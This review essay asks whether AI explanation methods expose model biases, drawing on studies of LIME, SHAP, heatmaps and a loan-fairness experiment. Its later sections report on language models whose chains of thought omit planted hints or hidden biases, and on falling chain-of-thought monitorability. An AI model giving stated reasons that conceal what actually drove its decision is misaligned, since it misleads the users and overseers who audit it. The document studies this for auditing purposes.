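Nobody knows how often explanation methods reveal cues that researchers have not thought to plant, and there is little reason to assume the rate is high. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021) assessed prominent explanation tools of the time and found that many lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias.

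The calculation also assumes that nobody has tampered with the result, but people can deliberately make a model's explanations hide a bias. Rawal and colleagues tested a method called AXE for detecting this. It checks an explanation against the model's own decisions on real records:

1. For one record, AXE takes the features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. It finds the records that are most similar in those features alone.
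3. It predicts the model's decision for the first record from the model's decisions for these neighbours.
4. It repeats this for every record and reports how often the prediction was right.

If a model decides by sex, neighbours of the same sex receive the same decision, so an explanation that names sex scores close to 1. An explanation that names an irrelevant feature scores lower because neighbours matched on that feature receive different decisions. The researchers used lending and criminal-justice data to test models that relied on a protected feature while their explanations pointed to something else. In one lending test, the correct explanation scored 1.00 and the misleading one 0.68. AXE ranked the correct explanation higher in all ten test settings. Of two older measures that alter the inputs and record how the output changes, one failed in three settings and the other in seven.

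The tests all involved the same type of deception, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves, each naming a single feature. AXE also needs a record of the protected feature, and it cannot distinguish the use of postcode from the use of ethnicity if z equals g for every applicant. The neighbours by postcode are then the same people as the neighbours by ethnicity, so both explanations get the same score. The claim by Rawal and colleagues that AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute is therefore too strong for features that closely match each other.

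Defenders of explanation methods can accept these limits and still argue that an explanation is useful if it prompts a test that can prove something. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, could check their heatmaps of chest X-rays by swapping the side markers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. Huang and Hooker advise companies to treat plots as "signals, not proof" and to examine the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want expert verification of a model's predictions to replace post hoc explanations, consider these tools useful for debugging.

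This reply is convincing when an explanation suggests a bias. In the illustration with the better method, the explanations flag 250 models, and a decisive test can separate the 180 biased ones from the 70 sound ones. The explanations of the other 120 biased models show no sign of bias, so the auditor has no suspected bias to test for.

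## Studies of people who judge models with explanations

An explanation that points to a bias helps only if someone reads it correctly and acts on it. Researchers study this by giving people models with known faults and measuring how much they trust those models. Explanations make people's trust more accurate only if they widen the gap between ratings of sound and faulty models. If they raise every rating by one point, people trust the models more but judge them no better. To measure this, researchers need both sound and faulty models (or good and bad advice), and people who judge them with and without explanations. The experiment with 200 people and dog-breed classifiers included all of these, but several of the best-known studies did not.

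### Wolves, huskies and snow

The most favourable result comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent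 evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the cue.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore mentioned the snow only after seeing the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Snow is easy to see and name, and nearly half the students had thought of it unaided. Nobody judged a reliable classifier, so the drop from 10 students trusting the classifier to 3 could partly be general wariness. At least one student mentioned the snow and still trusted the classifier, since three trusted it at the end and only two had not mentioned the snow.

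Another of their experiments is cited less but is better evidence that explanations help people trust the right model. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the raw posts, including their headers, and relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of them about atheism. The other was trained on a version with many of these cues removed. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on the ordinary test (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0).

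Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both classifiers for a few posts and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. One hundred workers saw each version of the explanations. They were good at choosing the better classifier with every version, although the ordinary test score would have misled them. But they knew they were choosing between two classifiers, and an auditor with a single model can't make that comparison.

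### Data scientists and manipulated charts

People who build models for a living might be expected to do better than students and crowd workers. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts from American census data of 1994 whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Six of them worked with a readable additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia, and Caruana was also a co-author here. The other five used SHAP to examine a model made of many decision trees. The researchers had built six common problems into the task:

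| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
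| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The data scientists noticed 2.5 problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet the data scientists rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the artificial jump in income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Two others lost faith in the tools because the charts explained less than they had expected.

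The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The manipulated charts lowered confidence that the model was reasonable, but they did not significantly change confidence in the explanations or ratings of whether the model was ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably. For each type of chart, fewer than 6 percent of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant. Participants who had more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to be less willing to deploy the model.

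Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. Their survey supports this only in part. Nobody judged the model without charts, so the survey can't show whether the charts made people more trusting. Some participants also relied on the model's performance figures. The real and manipulated charts were shown for the same models, which were right about 90 percent of the time on test data, so anyone who relied on that score would have had no reason to change their rating. The survey does show that even nonsensical explanations did not make these professionals noticeably more reluctant to approve a model.

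### Transparent models and large errors

An explanation might fail because it is a poor approximation of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by showing people the model itself. In four experiments with about 3,800 participants, laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. With one exception, they chose apartments for which the versions made the same predictions, so differences in people's behaviour came from how they presented the model.

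The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. The researchers invented such an apartment to see whether people would notice that the prediction was far too high and correct it.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Corrections by people who saw the weights |
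|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole country | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | About the same |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two apartments with three bathrooms | Smaller |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A notice that the apartment was unusual | About the same |

Seeing the model's weights, rather than only its predictions, made people worse at correcting a large error, unless something drew their attention to the apartment itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload led people studying the weights to overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. Experiment 3 is harder to interpret because people could see their own first estimate when they gave the final one, and this may have pulled their answers away from the model's prediction.

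People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs, so they understood it better. But for ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On average, both groups would have done better by simply accepting the predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights also reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not confirm this difference.

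The participants were asked to estimate individual prices, not to decide whether the model was fit for use. The researchers had used the weights to find the model's weakness, noticing the large value for bathrooms and designing the unusual apartments to exploit it. Access to a model's workings can therefore help someone looking for faults, even if it distracts someone using the model to make a decision.

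### Clinicians with biased advice

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and other results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

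The clinicians first judged two cases alone, then six with advice from an AI model. For three of the six, the advice came from an ordinary model, and for the other three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers also showed heatmaps to 226 of the clinicians, chosen at random. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that the heatmaps were meant to be obviously wrong and that the team had expected clinicians to notice.

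The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without advice. With it, their accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased advice lowered accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients did not have. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They may therefore undo a good part of the loss or make it slightly worse. But the whole interval lies below the original loss of 11.3 points, so even these obvious heatmaps probably did not fully restore the clinicians' accuracy.

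This is the most direct of the medical tests, because it includes good and bad advice, with and without explanations. Its main weakness is that the clinicians answered a web survey and had no real patients to examine. Each also saw only three cases with biased advice, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A clinician who used the same model every day might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80, or might get used to its advice and stop checking.

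A smaller experiment tested whether adding heatmaps to an AI's predictions makes doctors more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with the AI's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions and to 88.5 percent with the heatmaps, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

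The review rated only eight studies, 15.7 percent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise compared LIME and LRP with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer. The counterfactual images scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings can help designers make a tool that people like, but they do not show whether participants had good reason to trust the model.

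### Unfair decisions, protected features and proxies

Recognising a spurious cue such as bone density takes medical knowledge, but most people would recognise a loan decision based on gender as unfair. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would still recognise the unfairness if the model used a proxy for gender. The researchers analysed answers from 350 crowd workers in the United States, who predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The workers had advice from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased against women.

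The applicants' data came from a real lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or university. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, and the model had learned to count women's colleges against applicants. In both versions, the model predicted on-time repayment for 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men. The researchers measured fairness by the ratio

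$$\text{parity}=\frac{\text{share of women with a favourable decision}}{\text{share of men with a favourable decision}}$$

Each of the 350 participants judged ten applicants, and 206 of them also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. The model alone had an adverse impact ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

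More people recognised that the model was unfair when the charts showed gender, but charts that showed the university made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was. In both cases, people who saw the charts made favourable predictions for fewer women than people who saw only the advice did, so their decisions were less fair. Participants were still consistently fairer than the model alone.

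The written comments suggest how this happened. Without charts, people judged universities by what they already knew about them, but with charts, some followed the model and described women's colleges as bad universities. Many wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, but others accepted the bias. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

This harm may be overstated, because Goyal and colleagues counted neutral answers as agreement with the model. A participant who noticed the bias, distrusted the prediction and chose "neutral" was therefore recorded as following it. The comments show that some people who objected to the use of gender did answer this way.

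After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model's favourable rate for women was only about 65 percent of that for men. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges were associated with women. They all then judged ten more applicants. The effects depended on what else people could see:

| Information | Gender version | University version |
|---|---|---|
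| Bias disclosed, no charts | No significant change | No significant change |
| Bias and link to colleges disclosed, no charts | Not tested | More people saw unfairness, but decisions were no fairer |
| Bias disclosed, with charts | More women got favourable decisions, but parity did not improve significantly | The model seemed less fair, and parity improved |
| Bias and link to colleges disclosed, with charts | Not tested | More people saw unfairness, and parity improved |

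The improvement with charts mostly made up for the harm they had done earlier. People who had both charts and disclosures recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. The disclosures also required someone to have already measured the bias and traced it to women's colleges, so an explanation that works only after this step is of little help in finding the proxy.

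Goyal and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on protected features. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after the AI's advice and explanations were gone. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who saw that a model used a protected feature thought it less fair and overruled it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. Both experiments show why researchers should measure decisions as well as opinions, since a person may correctly think that a model is unfair and still not know which of its decisions to change.

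### How partial understanding can produce misplaced trust

Partial understanding of a model means knowing some, but not all, of what its decisions depend on. It becomes dangerous when people fill the gaps with guesses. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people over-generalise from explanations and are overconfident when they read information into them that is not there. People were more likely to make these mistakes when the explanations were easy to understand. For example, a doctor who sees a heatmap highlighting the lungs in one X-ray may conclude that the model always relies on the lungs.

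Some people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of quality, whatever it contains. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another trusted a tool more because it displayed the model at all. However, the experiments do not show that explanations generally raise trust. The manipulated charts lowered confidence in the model, so people did respond to the content. With the dog-breed classifiers, every type of explanation lowered the typical rating of the biased model. Confidence rose slightly in the first apartment experiment but not in the second.

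People may also trust a model because its explanation agrees with what they already believe. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that a doctor might follow bad advice because the explanation fits the doctor's own view of the case, even if the model's reasoning does not. They add that hindsight can strengthen this illusion of understanding, because people who have read an explanation may feel they could have predicted the output. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but some evidence fits it. One data scientist found a manipulated chart convincing because it seemed natural that an educated, married white person would have a high income. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) quotes Kaur as being surprised that people explained away oddities in the data by "creating narratives".

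None of these studies isolated the effect of an explanation agreeing with people's expectations. The survey of data scientists came closest, since they had less confidence in the same model when its charts looked odd. But those charts were also false, so it was reasonable to lose confidence. A better test would give two groups true but partial explanations of the same biased model, only one of which fits their expectations. For instance, if a model used both the lungs and the hospital's tag, one group of doctors would be shown only its use of the lungs and the other only its use of the tag. The results with clinicians suggest that agreement is not the only factor, because many of them followed biased advice even though the heatmaps highlighted bones.

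A third possibility is that people find one flaw, correct it and then stop looking. No study described here tested this, but researchers could plant an obvious tag and a faint blur in the same model, let some participants find and remove the tag, and measure how long they kept searching and how much they trusted the repaired model. A comparison group would receive the same repaired model without having found anything.

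Finding a flaw in a model should often make people more suspicious of the rest of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 models learned from carefully collected data and 500 from carelessly collected data. Each model may have a visible bias, a hidden one or both. Within each group, the two biases occur independently, each with a 10 percent chance if the data was collected carefully and a 50 percent chance if it was not.

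| Data | Models | Visible bias | Both biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Careless | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 130 |

Before anyone examines a model, the chance that it has the hidden bias is 30 percent. If an auditor finds the visible bias, that chance rises to 130 out of 300, or 43 percent, because the model probably learned from careless data. Removing the visible bias does not affect the hidden one, so an auditor who feels reassured after the repair has drawn the wrong conclusion, even though everything they know about the model is true. The researchers who rejected their neural networks after finding the asthma rule reasoned correctly in this respect.

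### Keeping understanding and trust apart

Much of this evidence counts against explanations as a source of trust, but less of it counts against them as a source of understanding. Ribeiro and colleagues linked the two, arguing that people's trust depends on how well they understand a model's behaviour. But a developer can learn from LIME that a classifier relies on snow and still decide whether to use it by testing it on wolves on grass. On this view, people should use explanations to understand a model and tests to decide whether to trust it. Some of the data scientists in the survey already worked this way. One refused to approve the model because there was no overall test score or confidence interval. Jabbour likewise wants researchers to identify biased behaviour through careful validation before a model reaches clinicians.

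The division makes sense if the tests vary what the model might be relying on, such as the hospital or the background. But people may find it hard to separate understanding from trust when an explanation appears next to the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual cases. Their fourth experiment supports the warnings, but they call for further tests of the other two proposals.

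Telling users about test results is not a complete solution either. In the loan experiment, people who saw no charts learned of a test result showing that the model had favoured men, and their decisions did not change significantly. They knew the model was unfair on average but still had to decide which of its predictions to overrule. A developer with the same result can retrain the model or withhold it, rather than leave each user to correct its predictions.

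## Whether language models' stated reasons reveal their biases

Language models often give reasons for their answers without being asked. If these reasons always named whatever had influenced the answer, anyone could look for biases by reading them. Researchers check this with paired-input tests, in which they change one feature of the input and, if the decision changes, see whether the stated reasons cite that feature. For example, if a model approves a loan application that lists one religion and rejects an otherwise identical one that lists another, and neither answer gives religion as a reason, the explanations may have left out what made the difference. The test needs many such pairs because many models give varying answers even to identical inputs.

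### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. When reinforcement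 learning, which trains models using rewards, led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Newer measurements vary widely. Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models whose parameters are public, and found rates between 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rates also depend on how the text is classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 chains of thought gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

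The gap between a model's private reasoning and its visible answer was larger. By a simple keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their private reasoning texts, compared with 28.6 percent of their answers. Many users see only the answer. Developers may be reluctant to release the raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

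A planted hint is also unusually easy to report, because it is a distinct piece of text that the model can point to. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested less explicit influences. They asked 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Some prompts summarized the user's political views, while others included only raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model could infer the same views. In all 15 models, when an answer followed the user's views, the chain of thought was less likely to record the decision to follow them if the model had had to infer them. Among the 11 models with ratings of how clear each cue was, the gap was still 13 to 14 percentage points for equally clear cues.

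Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps in detecting this influence. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning included and at most 0.02 lower without it, so most of what the model could detect was already in the question and the answer.

### A search for biases that the reasons omit

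Biases that a model learned in training are harder to study than hints, because nobody knows beforehand what they are. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their black-box pipeline looks for features that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons.

They applied it to seven models from 2025 and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a job (1,336 résumés, from an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks), approving loans (2,500 invented applications) and admitting students to a university (1,500 invented applications). The search has six steps.

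1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might sway a decision. It proposed 256 for the loan task.
2. Another language model rewrites each input in two versions, for example with a man's name and with a woman's. A third compares a sample of the pairs and rejects features whose versions differ in other ways that matter. This removed 42 percent of the features left after duplicates. Résumé length was one of them, because the longer versions also listed more achievements.
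3. The tested model decides on the original inputs. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30 percent of its answers, the pipeline drops that feature, since the model is not hiding it.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 inputs, and then on more. The pipeline looks at the pairs in which the decision flipped, and drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30 percent of these.
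5. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the flips go mostly in one direction.
6. The pipeline tightens the threshold for significance to allow for the number of features tested.

The fifth step deals with random variation. If b decisions flip in favour of a feature and c flip against it, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that, out of 2,500 loan applications, 200 flip in favour of one group and 107 flip against it. The difference is 93 and the total number of flips is 307, so the statistic is 93²/307, or about 28. If there were no bias, a value this large would occur in about one in ten million tests. If 1,000 flipped one way and 907 the other, the difference would still be 93, but the statistic would be about 4.5, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

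A 3 percent chance is too high when there are many tests, as the brain scan of the dead salmon showed. The pipeline therefore divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features it tests. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the loan task, 84 features remained after the third step, so each needed a p-value below about 0.0006. The pipeline also stops testing a feature early if the evidence is already overwhelming or the feature has almost no chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the computation.

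### Religion in a loan application

In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, and neither answer mentioned religion. The stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income, while the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

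Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 approvals (p < 0.000001). Religion appeared as a reason in 12.4 percent of the answers where the decision had flipped, well below the 30 percent limit. Someone who read a single pair of answers would probably have found two sensible assessments of debt. Even after reading hundreds and occasionally seeing religion mentioned, they would still have had to notice that it affected decisions more often than the stated reasons showed.

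The pipeline reported 52 such biases across the seven models. They include some that people had already found by hand, such as gender and race, and some that earlier manual studies had not covered:

| Model | Task | Favoured feature | Difference in approval | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
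| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loans | Formal writing | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

Every gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older prejudices, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task covered only software engineering jobs, so the direction of the bias might differ for other occupations, such as nursing.

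Not all of these dependences are necessarily unwanted. An employer might reasonably value an employee who speaks Spanish, even if the job description doesn't ask for it. A small follow-up with four other models compared four languages to find out what lay behind the preference for Spanish speakers. Spanish raised approval by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French and German made little difference, and Mandarin clearly helped in only one model. This suggests that the models were reacting partly to the ethnic background they associate with Spanish, but none of these effects remained statistically significant after the full correction for multiple tests.

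### How strong the evidence is

The effects are small, 3.4 points on average and never more than 6.0. That is partly by design, because the pipeline removes everything that the models cite, and the models did cite many of the strongest influences. Living near the workplace raised a candidate's chances by 20 points in one test, and the reasons always cited it. Good English raised them by 21.5 points in another, and the reasons cited it 79 percent of the time. The following table shows what happened to the features in the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, counting each feature once for every model:

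| Task | Cited routinely | Cited when decisions flipped | No significant effect | Reported as hidden biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 80 | 274 | 165 | 21 |
| Loans | 418 | 355 | 122 | 17 |
| Admissions | 377 | 50 | 36 | 11 |
| All | 875 | 679 | 323 | 49 |

The models cited about four fifths of the features often enough for the pipeline to drop them. Someone who read the stated reasons would therefore have learned of many possible influences and missed a smaller number of weaker ones. The citations may still not have been faithful, because the pipeline never tested whether the 875 routinely cited features had any influence.

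Small effects can still matter. A difference of 3 percentage points changes about 30 decisions in every 1,000, and a bank or employer that uses the same model for every application repeats the bias each time.

Only 67 percent of the 52 biases have a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero. The method used for these intervals treats the two versions of the applications as if they came from separate groups of people. McNemar's test uses the fact that they are the same applications, so it can detect smaller differences. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't refute the test's result, though it is a reason to repeat the experiment before relying on that bias. Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline cases. That reasoning applies to the number of biases, but the size of an effect that has just passed a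 strict threshold is more likely to be an overestimate.

Moving the 30 percent citation limit a little would change few results, because only 8 percent of the features that had flipped some decisions had citation rates between 20 and 40 percent. The definition of a citation matters more. The pipeline counts a feature as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it as "not a factor". If the feature did change the decision, such a denial is more misleading than not mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, sometimes calling them irrelevant to the loan. The pipeline reported no hidden biases for Grok in admissions, but this was largely because Grok mentioned so many features, and it may still have been biased.

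Another weakness is that the rewritten versions can differ in more than the trait being tested. In one example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded application for a holiday loan and approved a formal one, but the formal version also mentioned that the applicant's family would come along.

Finally, the pipeline can't test for a bias that hasn't been proposed. When the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour or penalise a feature, the pipeline caught 34 of 40 planted biases. But the 20 features came from the pipeline's own list, so the 85 percent success rate applies only once a feature has been proposed. The first step also looks for features that might influence "a malicious or biased human". This works well for finding prejudices that people share, but it could easily miss a cue that no person would care about, such as an odd file format. A single run can also miss biases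 involving familiar features. In five runs on the same model and task, the pipeline found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice.

### Telling a bias from general instability

Paired-input tests have a more basic problem, which is that a model may change its answer after any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions when the researchers changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is no evidence that gender in particular mattered. Yang and colleagues then re-examined a published test of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 comparisons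 were significant.

This affects how to read other large audits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding demographic details to clinical cases changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3 percent. A reader can't tell how much of this is bias without knowing how many answers would have changed after a harmless edit of the same length. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) does use a noise baseline, of 5 percent. Across 11 models, demographic details flipped 2.2 percent of decisions, while appeals to authority flipped 5.8 percent and changes of framing flipped 5.0 percent. It concludes that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective. But with about 50 cases per application area, it could reliably detect only flip rates of 10 percent or more, so it could easily have missed biases as small as those in the loan task.

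The search by Arcuschin and colleagues avoids most of this problem because it tests the direction of the flips. A model that reacts erratically to any change in wording should flip about as often in one direction as in the other. The test does not remove a side effect that always comes with the same version, such as the family holiday. A paraphrase baseline would not remove it either, but it would indicate how much an edit of that size can affect the model's answers. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias when they tested for direction in a task that matches short biographies to occupations, so a strict baseline need not hide real biases.

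### Reasons that help to predict a model

The most favourable evidence for stated reasons comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their observers were five other language models, which made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

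$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the share of correct predictions, and NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain". If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, the score is 0.04/0.20, or 20 percent. The 18 models in the study scored between 11 and 37 percent on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The models' own explanations also helped observers more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so a model's explanations seem to draw on some information about its decisions that an outsider lacks.

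However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Such cases did not usually involve protected features. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. This is compatible with the hidden biases in the loan task, because if religion shifts approval by 3.7 points, an observer who knows about debt and credit scores but not about religion will still predict nearly every decision correctly. An explanation can therefore help someone predict a model's decisions without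 helping them detect discrimination.

### Are reasoning models more open?

Evidence is mixed on whether models trained to reason at length report their influences more fully. In an earlier study by Chua and Evans that used planted hints, reasoning models mentioned the hint in 59 percent of cases and ordinary models in 7 percent. But Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found three hidden biases in each for the loan task.

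They also state that both models cited about 97 percent of the features that had a significant effect, but this figure seems to be wrong. For QwQ-32B, it was calculated as 96 of 99 features. Their breakdown of the same run shows that the model cited 71 of these 96, and that the other 25 had no significant effect. The comparison therefore rests on three biases in each model, which is too few to show that reasoning makes no difference.

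The trend may be reversing among the newest models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The model can also do more tasks without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes. Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in more powerful models, though some unfaithful reasoning remains. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

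### Behavioural tests as an alternative

Behavioural tests can find biases that no person has thought of in advance, contrary to an assumption behind the case for explanations as the main tool. Lapuschkin and colleagues considered it practically impossible to try every variation of an input. The search for hidden biases doesn't try them all, but a language model that had read 30 loan applications could propose more than 250 features to test, and some of them turned out to matter. Behavioural tests found the bias in all 52 reported cases, while the available explanations usually omitted it. This is evidence against calling explanations the main available tool for language models that make decisions about people.

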